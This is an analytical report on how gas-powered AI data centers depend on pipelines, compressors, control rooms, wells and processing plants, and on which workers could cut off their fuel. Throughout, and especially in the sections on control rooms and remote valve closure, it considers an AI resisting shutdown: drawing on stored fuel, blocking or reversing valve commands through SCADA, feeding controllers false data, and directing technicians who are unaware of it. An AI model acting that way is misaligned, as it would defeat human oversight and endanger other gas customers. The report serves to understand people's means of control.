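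Other customers would shorten these times considerably. If they drew a combined 840 MMcf/d, the average pipeline capacity in Greenblatt's data, they would use up the 54 million cubic feet in about an hour and a half. Pipeline companies also use line pack every day to meet morning and evening peaks in demand, so line pack may already be low when a failure occurs.

Underground storage holds far more gas. Greenblatt counts over 400 US sites, with a combined working capacity of about 4,750 billion cubic feet in 2013. A one-gigawatt plant burns about 72 billion cubic feet a year, so full storage could supply about 66 such plants for a year if nobody else used the gas. A data center near a storage site might keep receiving gas long after the wells stopped producing. The gas would still have to travel through pipelines, and many sites need compressors to raise its pressure as it leaves storage.

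Some data centers are starting to treat the pipeline as their fuel reserve. In May 2026 the pipeline company Williams announced a 13-year deal to provide up to 164 MMcf/d of capacity on its Transco pipeline to a large data center in the Northeast. The project, called Atlas, is planned to start at the end of 2026 (Williams, *WMB Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). It is meant to supply backup generators with gas instead of diesel. DiChristopher and Staines report that Larry Larsen, Williams's chief operating officer, said people had assumed such backup required compressed or liquefied gas stored on site, but that pipelines have "tremendous storage capacity".

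At 164 MMcf/d, good engines could produce about 830 MW. Running them for a full day would take three times as much gas as the 100 km of pipe releases in the example, so a long grid outage would require gas to keep entering the pipeline. The deal also gives the pipeline company control over the backup fuel, because a data center that gives up its diesel needs the pipeline's staff to keep the gas coming. It could have used a full diesel tank whatever the pipeline company did.

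### Fuel stored at the site or delivered by truck

Natural gas cooled to about −162°C becomes liquefied natural gas (LNG), which takes up roughly 1/600 of the space. Even as LNG, a day's supply for a one-gigawatt plant would fill a tank 25 m across and 19 m high. Compressed natural gas (CNG) needs no extreme cooling but takes up about twice as much space as LNG.

The table shows what one day at full output would require. It assumes a heat rate of 8,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour for every fuel, 10,000-gallon LNG tankers, CNG trailers that hold 400,000 cubic feet of gas, and 8,000-gallon diesel tankers.

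| Fuel | Volume for one day | Truckloads | One truck every |
|---|---|---|---|
| LNG | 9,300 m³ (2.5 million gallons) | About 250 | 6 minutes |
| CNG at 250 bar | About 20,000 m³ | About 490 | 3 minutes |
| Diesel | 5,600 m³ (1.5 million gallons) | About 190 | 8 minutes |

Replacing a pipeline with trucks would make the plant much more dependent on human work. If each driver made two LNG deliveries a day, the plant would need about 125 drivers on duty each day, plus the people who liquefied the gas and loaded the tankers. That may be more people than work at the power plant.

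Trucks are more practical for small loads, such as a site's first generators while its lateral pipeline is unfinished. A 50 MW first phase would need about 25 CNG trailers a day. Trucks could also supply part of a large site after its pipeline closed, if whoever controlled the computers switched most of them off.

Data centers that use grid power commonly keep one or two days of diesel for their backup generators. Backup arrangements vary more at sites that make their own power. Holbrook and colleagues list separate pipeline connections, stored LNG and dual-fuel machines as ways to keep operating if the gas supply fails. Dual-fuel machines can burn either gas or a liquid fuel such as diesel, and some can switch while running. The spark-ignited gas engines that many AI developers are buying cannot run on diesel, so a site that relied on them would need LNG, CNG or separate diesel generators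 as backup.

Stored fuel would let an AI keep running after people closed the pipeline. A one-day reserve could last about ten days if the site cut its power use to a tenth. That might be enough to keep a few important programs running while the AI, or people helping it, tried to restore the supply. However, a reserve of that size is hard to hide, and people could stop the steady line of trucks needed to refill it.

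### Main lines and laterals

Closing a main line could harm many people unconnected to the data center, because the line may also supply cities, factories and grid power plants. If pressure in a town's gas network falls too low, heaters and stoves go out, and technicians have to visit each building to shut off the gas and later relight the appliances. *Reliable Energy* (2025), a report by the National Petroleum Council, an industry group that advises the US energy secretary, calls this work slow, labor-intensive and costly. Pipeline staff worried about an AI at one data center would have good reason to hesitate before closing a main line.

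They could avoid this harm by closing the lateral that serves only that campus. Closing a valve is routine. According to INGAA, pipelines have valves every 5–20 miles that normally stay open, and operators close them to isolate a section for repair. Newly built lines must have valves that work automatically or by remote control.

Closing a lateral also cuts off a plant's gas quickly, because it separates the plant from the line pack in the main pipeline. A 30 km lateral of 16-inch pipe would release only about 3 million cubic feet as its pressure fell from 60 to 40 bar, enough to generate one gigawatt for 22 minutes. Even if the engines could drain the pipe to 10 bar, the gas would last less than an hour. After that, the computers could run only on batteries, stored fuel or a grid connection.

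Some data centers share a lateral. Williams built its Aristotle pipeline in Ohio larger than its first customers needed so it could also supply later data centers in the area. Closing a shared line like this would stop several power plants, though households could still keep their gas supply. Smaller sites may get their gas from a local utility. One Gas, for example, has agreed to deliver 20 MMcf/d to a data center in Oklahoma, enough for about 100 MW. The utility could shut off that site's connection and keep the rest of its network running.

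A second gas source weakens this control, and how much depends on where it joins. If two main lines feed the same lateral, the site can keep running if it loses one of them, but closing the lateral still stops all the gas. If each main line has its own lateral, people have to close both laterals, and two different companies may operate them. Developers do seek more than one source. S&P Global reports that a roughly 20-mile lateral for one of Williams's Ohio power projects will connect to two interstate pipelines owned by other companies.

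A site that has lost its only lateral cannot quickly build another. Holbrook and colleagues cite a 13-mile lateral in Louisiana that needs no compressors, yet is due to take 19 months from its federal filing to its first gas. Texas allows developers to build pipelines with fewer approvals, and some now build their own. Even there, the work requires construction crews and a connection to somebody's main line, so people would have many chances to notice it and refuse.

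### Inspection, repair and overhaul

Pipelines need regular fieldwork, but most of it is infrequent. US federal safety rules have long set minimum inspection frequencies. The table gives the usual ones for transmission pipelines in thinly populated areas. Lines near more people need more frequent patrols.

| Work | Minimum frequency |
|---|---|
| Check the electrical equipment that protects the pipe from corrosion | Six times a year |
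| Patrol the route, by air or on the ground | Once a year, or twice at road and rail crossings |
| Survey for leaks | Once a year |
| Inspect and partly turn the emergency valves | Once a year |
| Test the emergency shutdown equipment at compressor stations | Once a year |
| Assess the condition of the pipe where a failure could harm many people | Every seven years |

To assess a pipe's condition, crews often send a device called a pig through it. The gas pushes the pig along while its sensors detect dents and corrosion. If crews find serious damage, they close the valves on either side, vent the gas between them and repair or replace the pipe. Gas keeps flowing when crews miss a patrol or a leak survey, but a small defect is more likely to grow unnoticed, usually over years.

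Compressors need attention sooner, because they are the same kinds of machine as the data center's generators. ICF assumes a compressor runs 6,000 hours a year. On the generators' maintenance schedules, that would mean a minor engine service every four months, an overhaul of the cylinder heads after a little over three years, and a turbine hot-section repair after about four. Greenblatt estimates about 45% of the pipelines' gas engine capacity has been in service for more than 50 years. The older engines are not necessarily fragile, because the large, slow machines of that period were designed to run for years without stopping.

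The compressors probably need fewer workers than the power plant they supply. Excluding fuel, ICF's gas turbine compressor would cost $0.77 million a year to operate. If all of that went on staff, it would pay for about five workers at $150,000 each. The compressor normally moves enough gas for 1.5 GW, so six such stations would need at most about 20 workers per gigawatt, compared with the estimated 40–100 at a 500-engine power plant. The real number is probably lower because some of the money pays for parts, although crews who look after the pipe would add to it.

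The failure rates used for generators give a rough idea of how long the compressors would last if all these workers left. Suppose a route has six stations, each station has four compressors and needs three, and nobody repairs the ones that fail. With a mean time to failure of 2,300 hours, there is an even chance that at least one station will have fewer than three working compressors after 16 days. With the newer figure of 600 hours, the chance is even after four days.

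Those times are similar to the one to three weeks for which an untended power plant could carry its full load, but the effect is milder because a station with two of its three necessary compressors still moves much of the gas. Losing all four compressors would take about 200 days on average at the older failure rate, or less if servicing were missed, and 52 days at the newer rate. Generator failures would therefore probably limit the computers' power before worn-out compressors did.

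A safety shutdown could end the supply much sooner. Compressor stations have systems that stop the engines and vent gas from the station's pipes when they detect a leak or an unexpected fall in pressure. A false alarm can also trigger these systems. After any shutdown, the station stays off until someone restarts it.

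## Pipeline control rooms and automation

Each of the largest US gas pipeline networks probably needs only a few dozen controllers, who work from one main room. Computers at the compressor stations handle second-by-second operation, so gas might keep flowing for days if the control room were unstaffed. Controllers have more leverage than this suggests, because they can close a distant valve within minutes. But their commands pass through software that an AI might influence, while technicians can close a valve by hand without that software.

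### A gas controller's shift

Controllers use a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which collects readings from equipment along the pipeline and carries commands back. *Control Room Practices and Change Management*, an older presentation by Boss for INGAA, describes a local computer that runs the equipment at each compressor or metering station and a remote terminal unit that links the computer to the displays, database and modeling software in the control room.

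Pipeline companies plan each day around customers' requests, called nominations, which state how much gas a customer wants to put into the pipeline at one point and take out at another. The US gas day starts at 9 a.m. Central Time, and customers have five standard deadlines to make or change nominations, two before the day starts and three during it. Somebody has to nominate about 200 million cubic feet of gas a day for a one-gigawatt power plant. The pipeline company confirms the requests it can carry. Controllers then choose which compressors and storage sites to use, and change the plan if a machine fails.

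Kinder Morgan's *Gas Controller (Natural Gas)* (2026), a job notice for the Tennessee Gas Pipeline, describes the work of a controller. Controllers in Houston work 12-hour day and night shifts. They watch pressures and flows on several screens, start and stop compressors, and open or close valves to reroute gas or isolate a section. They must respond to each alarm within a set time. If a machine needs hands-on work, they call a field technician. At the end of the shift, they brief the next controller.

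The job is entry-level and a degree is optional, but new controllers must pass the company's own tests before they can start. TC Energy's *Gas Controller* (2026), a notice from another large pipeline company, also requires controllers to be able to work from backup sites in Houston and Bryan, Texas, so losing one room would not end remote control.

### How many people it takes

Each control desk needs about four people, like the control-room post at a power plant. A week has 14 twelve-hour shifts, which Kinder Morgan's rotation divides among four crews. Companies seldom publish how many desks they have. If a large network has three to ten, it needs 12 to 40 controllers, plus supervisors and schedulers. That is fewer than the estimated 40–100 staff at a single 500-engine power plant, even though the controllers serve every customer on the network.

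Three controllers could cover a desk in an emergency. A desk needs 14 12-hour shifts a week, and federal guidance suggests a limit of five per person in any seven days, so three controllers could work up to 15 and two could work only ten. A company could therefore lose a quarter of its controllers, spread evenly across the desks, and stay within the suggested limit. A larger walkout would be harder to cover because some controllers are qualified to run only one desk.

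### What the federal rule requires

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the federal pipeline safety regulator, created the control-room rule in 2009, with the requirements for gas pipelines in 49 CFR 192.631. The rule sets no minimum number of controllers, but it requires companies to define controllers' duties and authority in writing and to set procedures for shift handovers.

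Companies must also limit controllers' working hours and give them enough time off between shifts for eight hours of continuous sleep. PHMSA's *Control Room Management Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2018) suggests a maximum of 14 hours on duty in any 24-hour period and 65 hours in any seven days. These limits are guidance, and a company may exceed them if it can show that doing so does not increase the risk of fatigue.

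The alarm requirements would help people notice if a person or software had tampered with what controllers see. Every month, companies must look for safety-related alarms that are switched off and for manually entered values that have replaced readings for longer than the work required. Every year, they must check that alarms go off at the right levels. When equipment or displays change, staff must compare the readings on the screen with those at the instrument. A false reading could still go unnoticed for weeks between monthly checks.

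If SCADA fails completely, a company may shut the pipeline down in a controlled way or run it manually by sending qualified staff to stations and valves, where they read gauges and report by phone or radio. Companies must test their communication plan for manual operation every year, and PHMSA advises them not to use equipment in the test that would probably be unavailable in a real failure. The drills give people practice at running a pipeline without the software that an AI might have compromised.

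A data center's own pipeline may be exempt from much of the rule. If a control room handles only transmission lines with no compressor station, only the requirements on fatigue, record-keeping and checking compliance apply. A developer that built a short lateral and ran it from its own control room could qualify, and the rule would then not require it to practice manual operation. If a large pipeline company ran the same lateral from its main control room, the full rule would apply.

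The rule also does not clearly require a human controller. *Control Room Management* (Herrin, 2016), a presentation for the Texas regulator, defines a controller as "a qualified individual" with authority over remote operations, so software cannot be a controller. But PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2009), the notice that created the rule, applies it to pipelines where controllers use SCADA. A pipeline that replaced all its controllers with software might therefore fall outside this rule, though other safety rules would still cover it.

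### What software already decides

Software controls most normal running, while people set its targets, handle unusual events and make repairs. The usual division looks like this:

| Task | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a station at the right pressure | Adjusts the compressors' speed | Set the target pressure |
| Starting a compressor | Carries out the start sequence | Order the start, or set the conditions for it |
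| Responding to dangerous pressure or a gas leak at a station | Stops machines and closes valves | Find the cause and clear the station to restart |
| Responding to a suspected break in the pipe | Raises an alarm; closes some valves | Judge the alarm, close other valves or send a technician |
| Repairing a compressor | Helps to diagnose the fault | Replace the part |

Software also determines what controllers notice, because they rely on it to pick out the readings that matter from more data than anyone could watch. TC Energy's network had 345 compressor stations and 2,500 metering stations in 2023, which together produced nearly a million data streams (BOE Report, 2023).

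Controllers can miss a real emergency even after the software raises an alarm. When a Columbia Gas pipeline burst at Sissonville, West Virginia, in 2012, the controller received more than a dozen pressure alerts. ISHN's *NTSB releases initial findings in Sissonville pipeline rupture* reports that the control room nevertheless learned of the break from another gas company, whose technician was nearby. The federal accident investigator, the NTSB (2014), recommended that Columbia choose its alert levels more carefully and tell controllers how to respond to them. Controllers who can overlook a burst pipe might also overlook software that is slowly changing how the pipeline runs.

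### Stations with nobody on site

Control room operators can start the compressors at an unstaffed station remotely. The station's computer checks that the valves are in the right positions, circulates oil, starts the engine or turbine and gradually puts the compressor under load. The computer stops the machine if it detects low oil pressure, strong vibration or overheating. Relief valves and overpressure shutdowns at the station protect the pipe even if the link to the control room fails.

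Even an emergency shutdown of a whole station does not necessarily cut off the main line. At Sabal Trail Transmission, an interstate pipeline in the Southeast, the shutdown system also sends gas around the stopped station, so the pipeline loses only that station's boost in pressure.

An AI that took over the control room would still need technicians to visit for routine servicing and inspections, and when a machine will not restart or a fault needs an on-site check.

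Some pipelines already run for long periods without anyone watching them. PHMSA's guidance covers companies whose controllers work from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays and are on call at other times, so their control rooms could be empty for 63 hours over a weekend. These systems are probably smaller and simpler than the interstate networks.

If a large pipeline's control room were empty, trouble would first arise when supply and demand no longer matched. Suppose a 500 km line of 36-inch pipe carries 1,000 million cubic feet of gas a day, and customers take 5% more than suppliers put in. The line then loses 50 million cubic feet a day. Based on the earlier calculation for 100 km of this pipe, its line pack is about 270 million cubic feet, enough to cover the shortfall for a little over five days. If a cold spell raised the shortfall to 20%, the same gas would last about 32 hours, and customers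 at the far end would lose pressure sooner.

Minor faults would add to the problem, because with the control room empty, stops that are normally brief would last until someone intervened. An AI with access to SCADA could restart the machines remotely and rebalance the flow, which could keep the pipeline working until the compressors wore out.

### How pipeline companies use AI

Pipeline companies mostly describe AI as an adviser to their controllers. TC Energy's *Better operational decision-making through machine learning* (2021) describes a tool called Autonomous Pipeline, which predicts the results of different operating choices and recommends some to controllers. The company called the tool "not fully autonomous". Enbridge has a similar tool that shows controllers how to move energy more efficiently, but the controllers make the decision, according to Inspectioneering's *Enbridge, Microsoft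 Collaborate on AI for Enhanced Safety, Emissions Reduction* (2024).

A newer TC Energy tool looks for combinations of compressors that use less fuel. It checks each of the company's US stations every 15 minutes, and gas control supervisors review its suggestions before anyone carries them out. *Natural gas pipeline operator drives major emissions reductions with AI-powered compression optimization*, published by the software's supplier, AVEVA, reports that TC Energy adopted 180 suggestions between June 2023 and January 2025. That is about nine a month, few enough for supervisors to consider each one carefully. If the tool produced hundreds a day, supervisors could end up approving them with little scrutiny.

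TC Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires staff to check the inputs and outputs of AI tools. It lists forecasting energy demand, detecting anomalies in pipeline operations and planning maintenance as typical uses of machine learning. The company can change the policy at any time. PHMSA's guidance already allows SCADA to take automatic safety actions without a controller, so human approval of AI advice depends largely on company policy.

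Many leak-detection programs also send readings and alarms to the controller, and PHMSA treats them as extensions of SCADA. A better program could find leaks sooner, but a crew would still have to confirm and repair them.

AI agents may be spreading faster in the gas industry's office work. NatGasHub.com, which sells automation software to the industry, announced its 1,000th AI agent in June 2026 (*NatGasHub.com Successfully Deploys Its 1,000th A.I. Agent*, 2026). This count does not show how much the agents can do without approval. But nominations are structured electronic requests, so an AI running a data center could plausibly order its own gas.

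AI could also take over controllers' work without replacing the technicians. Controllers already direct field crews by phone and message, and some crews may never meet the controllers. An AI in the controller's place could send technicians to repair a compressor, and they might do the work without knowing that an AI had ordered it. The AI would still depend on the technicians, but this would give them no leverage until they learned of a reason to refuse.

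### Stopping the gas remotely or by hand

A controller can shut a remotely operated valve on a data center's lateral from the control room. If an AI controlled the SCADA system, it might block that command, reopen the valve or show the controller false data. It could also use its access to cut off other customers. Outside intruders might also gain access to control systems, and an operator can shut down a pipeline out of concern about an intrusion, as Colonial Pipeline did with its fuel line in 2021.

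Controllers may also doubt their authority to act. Inspectors use PHMSA's 2024 form *Gas Control Room Management* to check whether company procedures cover a controller's authority during an emergency or a suspected leak or rupture. A dangerous AI at a customer's site is a different kind of emergency, so a controller might want a manager's approval before cutting off the gas. Under PHMSA's guidance, a manager who is not qualified for the task can tell a controller what to achieve but not which valve to close.

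Technicians can stop the gas without SCADA, but more slowly. When a pipeline exploded near Danville, Kentucky, in 2019, the controller received an alarm within a minute, but isolating the break took 55 minutes from the first sign of trouble. A technician closed the isolation valve, according to The Advocate-Messenger's *NTSB releases 2019 Lincoln County gas pipeline explosion summary report*. If closing a lateral also took 55 minutes, the gas left in the 30 km example would then run a one-gigawatt engine plant for up to another hour, so the generators would stop within about two hours of the decision to close it.

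The technician also needs to know which valve to close. In another incident at the Danville station, the controller suspected a rupture and asked the station operator to shut a valve by hand. The gas kept flowing because the problem was a valve that had malfunctioned. Neither the operator nor the controller had looked at the station's display.

New laterals may rely on hand-operated valves at first. Companies have had 14 days after a new line enters service to get its automatic or remote-controlled valves working. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2026), an April proposal, would allow 90 days, partly because connecting the valves to SCADA can be difficult. PHMSA expects most companies to finish sooner.

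Staff can also switch a compressor station to local control and operate it from the site instead of the control room. An AI watching the control room's signals would probably detect the switch and could learn that someone had arrived, because PHMSA lists local control and the presence of people at a normally unstaffed station among the signals that control rooms may monitor. But if a technician closed a valve, disconnected its remote drive and locked it, no command from the control room could reopen it, so the AI would need a person or a robot at the valve.

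## Gas wells and processing plants

A new shale gas well typically loses more than half its output in its first year. But a data center on the national pipeline network could probably keep running for years after all drilling stopped, because one power plant burns a small share of US gas. Losing the people who run processing plants would reduce supply much sooner. A campus that relied on its own wells would depend far more on drillers, because its gas supply could fall by about half within a year if they stopped work.

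### From the rock to the main pipeline

Most US gas comes from shale, a rock so dense that gas barely moves through it. A drilling crew bores down a mile or two, then turns the well sideways and continues through the shale, often for another two miles. The crew lines the hole with steel pipe and cement. A second crew pumps in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure to crack the rock, a process called hydraulic fracturing. The sand holds the cracks open so gas can flow into the well.

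At the surface, a separator removes most of the water and any oil. Gathering pipes and small compressors then move the gas to a processing plant, which typically treats it in three steps:

1. A chemical solution absorbs carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous gas that corrodes steel.
2. Dryers remove water vapor, which could otherwise form icy plugs in the pipes.
3. Refrigeration to around −100°C turns propane and other heavier hydrocarbons into liquids, which the company sells separately.

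"Dry" gas contains few of these heavier hydrocarbons, so it can skip the third step. RBN Energy, an energy research firm, puts Appalachian gas output in the first half of the 2020s at about 35 billion cubic feet a day (Bcf/d; 1 Bcf/d is 1,000 MMcf/d). About 11 Bcf/d of that came from the dry-gas part of the region, in northeastern Pennsylvania.

| Step | Typical work | When people are on site |
|---|---|---|
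| Drilling | Running the rig, lining the hole | Day and night, for several weeks per well |
| Fracturing | Running pumps, supplying sand and water | Day and night, for days or weeks per well |
| Producing wells | Checking equipment, removing water, restarting stopped wells | Occasional visits, daily at some wells |
| Gathering | Servicing compressors, repairing leaks | Occasional visits |
| Processing | Adjusting the process, restarting machines | Every shift at most large plants |

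A new gas well can flow under its own pressure with nobody there, but it also brings up water. If the water goes into a tank, a truck has to empty the tank. Many sites stop the well automatically when the tank is full, so an unattended well could shut down within days with plenty of gas still underground. In older wells with less pressure, water can also collect in the pipe and block the gas until somebody clears it.

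### How quickly a shale well declines

A shale well quickly drains the rock next to its cracks, and gas from farther away arrives slowly. Output therefore falls steeply at first and then levels off. Morgan (2018), in *Accounting for Serial Autocorrelation in Decline Curve Analysis*, gives the standard formula:

**q(t) = q₀ ÷ (1 + bDt)^(1/b)**

Here q(t) is the output after time t, q₀ is the initial output, and D is the initial rate of decline. The exponent b describes how much the decline slows as the well ages.

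The Haynesville field, in Louisiana and Texas, provides an example. Wood Mackenzie, a research company, reports that the field's output grew from 4 Bcf/d in 2017 to 14 Bcf/d in 2025. Three published figures are enough to draw a curve for its wells:

- **Initial output.** The gas producer Comstock Resources (2026) reports an average of 31 MMcf/d from 22 new wells.
- **The exponent b.** Oil & Gas Journal's *Shale gas recoveries* (2011) gives 1.1852 for the Haynesville.
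- **Output after two years.** SynMax's *Haynesville Break Evens*, an analysis of 1,169 recent wells, found that those with high initial rates kept 16% of their output and those with low rates kept 29%.

Rearranging the formula gives D = [(q₀ ÷ q)^b − 1] ÷ (b × t). For a well that keeps 16% of its initial rate after two years, D is (6.25^1.1852 − 1) ÷ (1.1852 × 2), or about 3.3 per year. For one that keeps 29%, D is about 1.4 per year. D can be greater than 1 because it is the decline rate only at the first moment of the well's life, and the decline starts to slow immediately.

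| Time since the well opened | Output, fast decline | Output, slow decline |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 31 MMcf/d | 31 MMcf/d |
| 1 year | 8.1 MMcf/d | 13.5 MMcf/d |
| 2 years | 5.0 MMcf/d | 9.0 MMcf/d |
| 5 years | 2.4 MMcf/d | 4.7 MMcf/d |
| 10 years | 1.4 MMcf/d | 2.7 MMcf/d |

The formula is less reliable for old wells. If b is greater than 1, it implies that a well's total production would grow without limit. EIA's *Oil and natural gas resources and technology* (2018) avoids this by holding the decline rate constant once it has slowed to 10% a year, which would take about eight years in this example.

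### How many wells one power plant needs

A one-gigawatt plant with good engines burns 197 MMcf/d, so six or seven new Haynesville wells could supply it on the first day. Suppose its owner then adds wells every three months, just enough to meet average demand until the next batch. The number of new wells falls over time, because the older ones still contribute some gas:

| Year of operation | New wells, fast decline | New wells, slow decline |
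|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | 12 |
| Second | 7 | 4 |
| Fifth | 5 | 3 |

These numbers combine an old value of b with data from newer, longer wells, so they need checking against real production. Pennsylvania's figures give a similar result. *Industry at a Glance* (2026), a summary by the Marcellus Shale Coalition, a trade group, puts the state's production at nearly 21 Bcf/d. A later edition shows that companies started 446 wells there in 2025. That is about four new wells a year for every 197 MMcf/d.

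Comstock's plans imply a higher number. RBN Energy's *Q1 2026 Earnings Calls* (2026) reports that the company expects to produce the equivalent of 1,250–1,400 MMcf/d in 2026 with nine rigs. RBN Energy reported earlier in the year that Comstock planned to bring 24 wells into production with four rigs in the western Haynesville, or six per rig. If all nine rigs matched that pace, the company would add about eight wells for every 197 MMcf/d it produced. Some of those wells are meant to increase output, so keeping it level would take fewer.

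Three to eight new wells a year is therefore a reasonable range after the first year or two. At Comstock's pace, one or two rigs could drill them. Rystad Energy (2025) found that wells in the western Haynesville decline more slowly than those in the older part of the field, so a plant there might need fewer. The owner would still want some spare wells. When Morgan fitted decline curves to 8,527 wells in the Marcellus, Appalachia's main shale field, many wells produced more or less than their curve predicted for months at a time.

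### If drilling stopped everywhere

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, used production records from about 15,000 fields to estimate how fast output would fall if companies stopped investing in oil and gas production (*The Implications of Oil and Gas Field Decline Rates*, September 2025). The IEA could not observe this "natural decline" directly because companies almost never stop investing in a working field. For conventional fields, it took the observed decline and removed the estimated effect of continued investment. For US shale, it projected the output of existing wells alone.

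World gas production would fall by an average of 9% a year over the next decade. US shale gas would fall much faster at first, losing nearly 350 billion cubic meters of annual output in 12 months. It would decline by an average of about 13% a year through 2035, leaving roughly a quarter of today's production.

The first year's loss is about 34 Bcf/d. Deloitte (2025), using EIA data, puts total US output at a record 108 Bcf/d in July 2025. After a year without drilling, about 74 Bcf/d would remain, ignoring the smaller decline in conventional fields. That is enough for roughly 375 one-gigawatt plants. Even the shale gas left in 2035 would probably be enough for about 100 such plants.

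Data centers as a group would still use only a modest share of today's output. If the 22.5 GW of on-site supply that Haubert forecasts for 2030 all ran on gas, it would burn about 4.4 Bcf/d, or 4% of that output. Enverus' *Data Center Gas Demand Is Surging* (2026), citing a June report from the same company, gives a lower base-case estimate of just over 1.3 Bcf/d in additional demand.

Whether a campus got the remaining gas would depend on its contracts and on government rationing, but it could afford to pay far more than most buyers. At an illustrative $4 per thousand cubic feet, a one-gigawatt plant would spend about $290 million a year on gas. A tenfold price increase would raise that to $2.9 billion, still well below Thomas's estimate of $10–12 billion in annual revenue per gigawatt. Households and factories would probably run short first. Drilling crews therefore have little leverage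 over a single campus on the pipeline network, because a strike would hurt many other people long before it affected the computers.

### Processing plants would stop sooner

The IEA assumes in its estimates that companies keep paying for daily operations. If the people who look after existing wells and processing plants also left, supply would fall much faster than the IEA estimates.

A processing plant's controls can hold temperatures and pressures steady, but its safety systems stop the process when they detect a leak, a fire or a dangerous pressure. Someone then has to find the cause and restart the process. The plant also has to stop if the liquids it removes are not sent away before its tanks fill up. An abandoned plant would probably run for somewhere between a few hours and a few weeks. This estimate is based on how the equipment works, since companies do not normally test how long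 a plant can run unattended.

An operator can deliberately stop a gas processing plant within minutes. When the plant stops, the wells that supply it have to stop too, unless they can send their gas elsewhere or flare it. One processing unit commonly handles about 200 million cubic feet of gas per day, almost exactly what a one-gigawatt power plant burns. Staffing two posts at the processing plant around the clock takes at least eight people, and the total might be 15 to 30 with mechanics and supervisors.

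Processing staff have leverage over a campus that gets all its gas from one plant, but much less over a campus on a large pipeline, which collects gas from many plants owned by different companies. If the staff of every plant left at once, the network would still have dry gas and underground storage, though the remaining supply would depend heavily on the region and season.

### Power plants beside gas fields

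Some developers are putting their campuses close to the wells. Chevron has agreed to supply power to a Microsoft data center in Reeves County, West Texas, for 20 years. Power Online's *Chevron Signs 20-Year Power Agreement With Microsoft For West Texas Data Center* (2026) gives the plant, Project Kilby, a planned capacity of about 2.67 GW, mostly from large turbines. At full output it would need roughly 530–610 MMcf/d of gas, depending on the turbines' efficiency.

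*Chevron inks deal to power Microsoft data center in Texas* (Lee, 2026) reports that Kilby would not initially have a grid connection. Construction had not started when the companies announced the agreement in June 2026. Chevron expected to make a final investment decision by the end of the year and deliver the first power in 2028, according to *Chevron strikes agreement with Microsoft to power Texas data center* (Washington Examiner, 2026).

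Pacifico Energy's planned GW Ranch project, in neighboring Pecos County, had received the country's largest air pollution permit of the year by August, according to *Data Center Developers in Texas Plan Massive New Gas Power Projects* (Baddour, 2026). In Appalachia, the gas producer EQT has agreed to supply 800 MMcf/d to a plant at Shippingport and 665 MMcf/d to one at Homer City, both in Pennsylvania (MarketBeat, 2025).

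Gas producers like these deals because they can sell gas they couldn't otherwise get to customers because pipelines are full. Bryan Clark of the law firm Bracewell (2026) says producers want more markets near their wells. A data center with a short route from the wells avoids the long-distance pipeline, including its control room and compressor stations, but it still needs gathering pipes, field compressors and usually a processing plant.

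The people who remain in a short supply chain have more leverage, especially if the campus uses only its own wells. Pennsylvania averages between three and four wells per site, so the 12 to 16 wells a one-gigawatt plant needs in its first year might occupy only four or five sites. A few well operators could close them all in a day. If drilling stopped after that first year, the wells would supply only 46–57% of the plant's full demand a year later, based on the decline curves. The AI could switch off some computers, but to run them all again it would need a drilling crew, another gas supplier or another source of power.

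A campus beside a gas field can buy gas from many existing wells instead of depending on a handful. An average Pennsylvania well yields about 1.7 MMcf/d, so a one-gigawatt plant would draw on roughly 115 of them. The campus can also connect to a regional pipeline as a backup. If that pipeline can quickly bring gas from other producers, a campus that has a contract with only one producer depends on it less.

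Ownership can become more concentrated even when many wells supply the gas, as Chevron's role at Kilby shows. Chevron produces gas in the Permian Basin, the oil and gas region around the site, and its subsidiary will sell the electricity. If Chevron also supplies most of the fuel, its managers could stop both the gas and the generators. Much Permian gas comes from oil wells, so the supply would also depend on decisions about oil production.

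### Burning gas with less processing

Generators can run on gas that has not been through a full processing plant. Oil companies already use field gas to power some drilling and fracturing equipment. Dry gas may need little more than a separator, a filter and a dryer. Gas with more liquids or impurities causes several problems:

- **Heavier hydrocarbons** can ignite too early in a piston engine, an effect called knock that damages pistons and bearings. Operators can prevent it by running the engine at lower power.
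- **Liquid droplets** can damage fuel valves and create hot spots in a turbine.
- **Hydrogen sulfide** forms acids when it burns, which corrode metal and make engine oil wear out faster.

Small treatment units can remove the worst of these impurities near the generators. A campus would then no longer depend on a large processing plant, but some of that plant's work would move to the power plant, where somebody would have to maintain the units and replace their chemicals and filters. The generators could also need more servicing. If poorer fuel cut the interval between engine services from 2,000 hours to 1,000, a 500-engine power plant would need about 80 services a week instead of 40.

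### Drilling automation and output per worker

Software already does much of the precise work of drilling. Rotary steerable systems, for example, use sensors and moving parts near the drill bit to steer the well while the whole pipe keeps turning. RBN Energy reports that Comstock planned to use them more in the deep, hot western Haynesville and they were already common in other fields. Some companies also direct their drilling from distant offices.

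Crews still move the rig between sites, lower steel pipe into the hole, cement it in place and repair machines. Fracturing needs another crew to connect high-pressure pipes and keep the pumps running. An AI could take over the planning and steering, but it would still need these workers, or robots that could replace them, to produce a new well.

Companies now get much more gas from each rig. Pennsylvania had 55 rigs at the end of 2014 and 18 in May 2026. It had 1,372 new wells in 2014, about three times as many as in 2025. Appalachian gas output still grew substantially between those years. Based on year-end rig counts, Pennsylvania had about 25 new wells per rig in both 2014 and 2025. Most of the improvement came from more productive wells, which had longer horizontal sections and more fracturing.

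Comstock is also drilling U-shaped "horseshoe" wells, which replace four short wells with two long ones and cut the drilling cost per foot by 35%. With fewer wells, crews move rigs less often and have less equipment to visit later.

Output per worker has probably risen less than output per rig, because longer wells need more fracturing and Pennsylvania's 12,180 producing wells need some attention no matter how few rigs are drilling. An AI might need the crews of only one or two rigs to keep one gigawatt running on dedicated wells, but it would need them every year.

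## Who may lawfully cut off the gas

A technician may be able to close a gas valve in a minute but have no legal right to do so. A data center's owner can lawfully stop taking gas at any time, but US pipeline companies generally have to keep serving paying customers. The emergency powers in gas law deal with shortages and unsafe pipelines, so an official who wanted to cut off a running site because its AI was dangerous would probably have to rely on broader defense or disaster laws, which are untested for this purpose.

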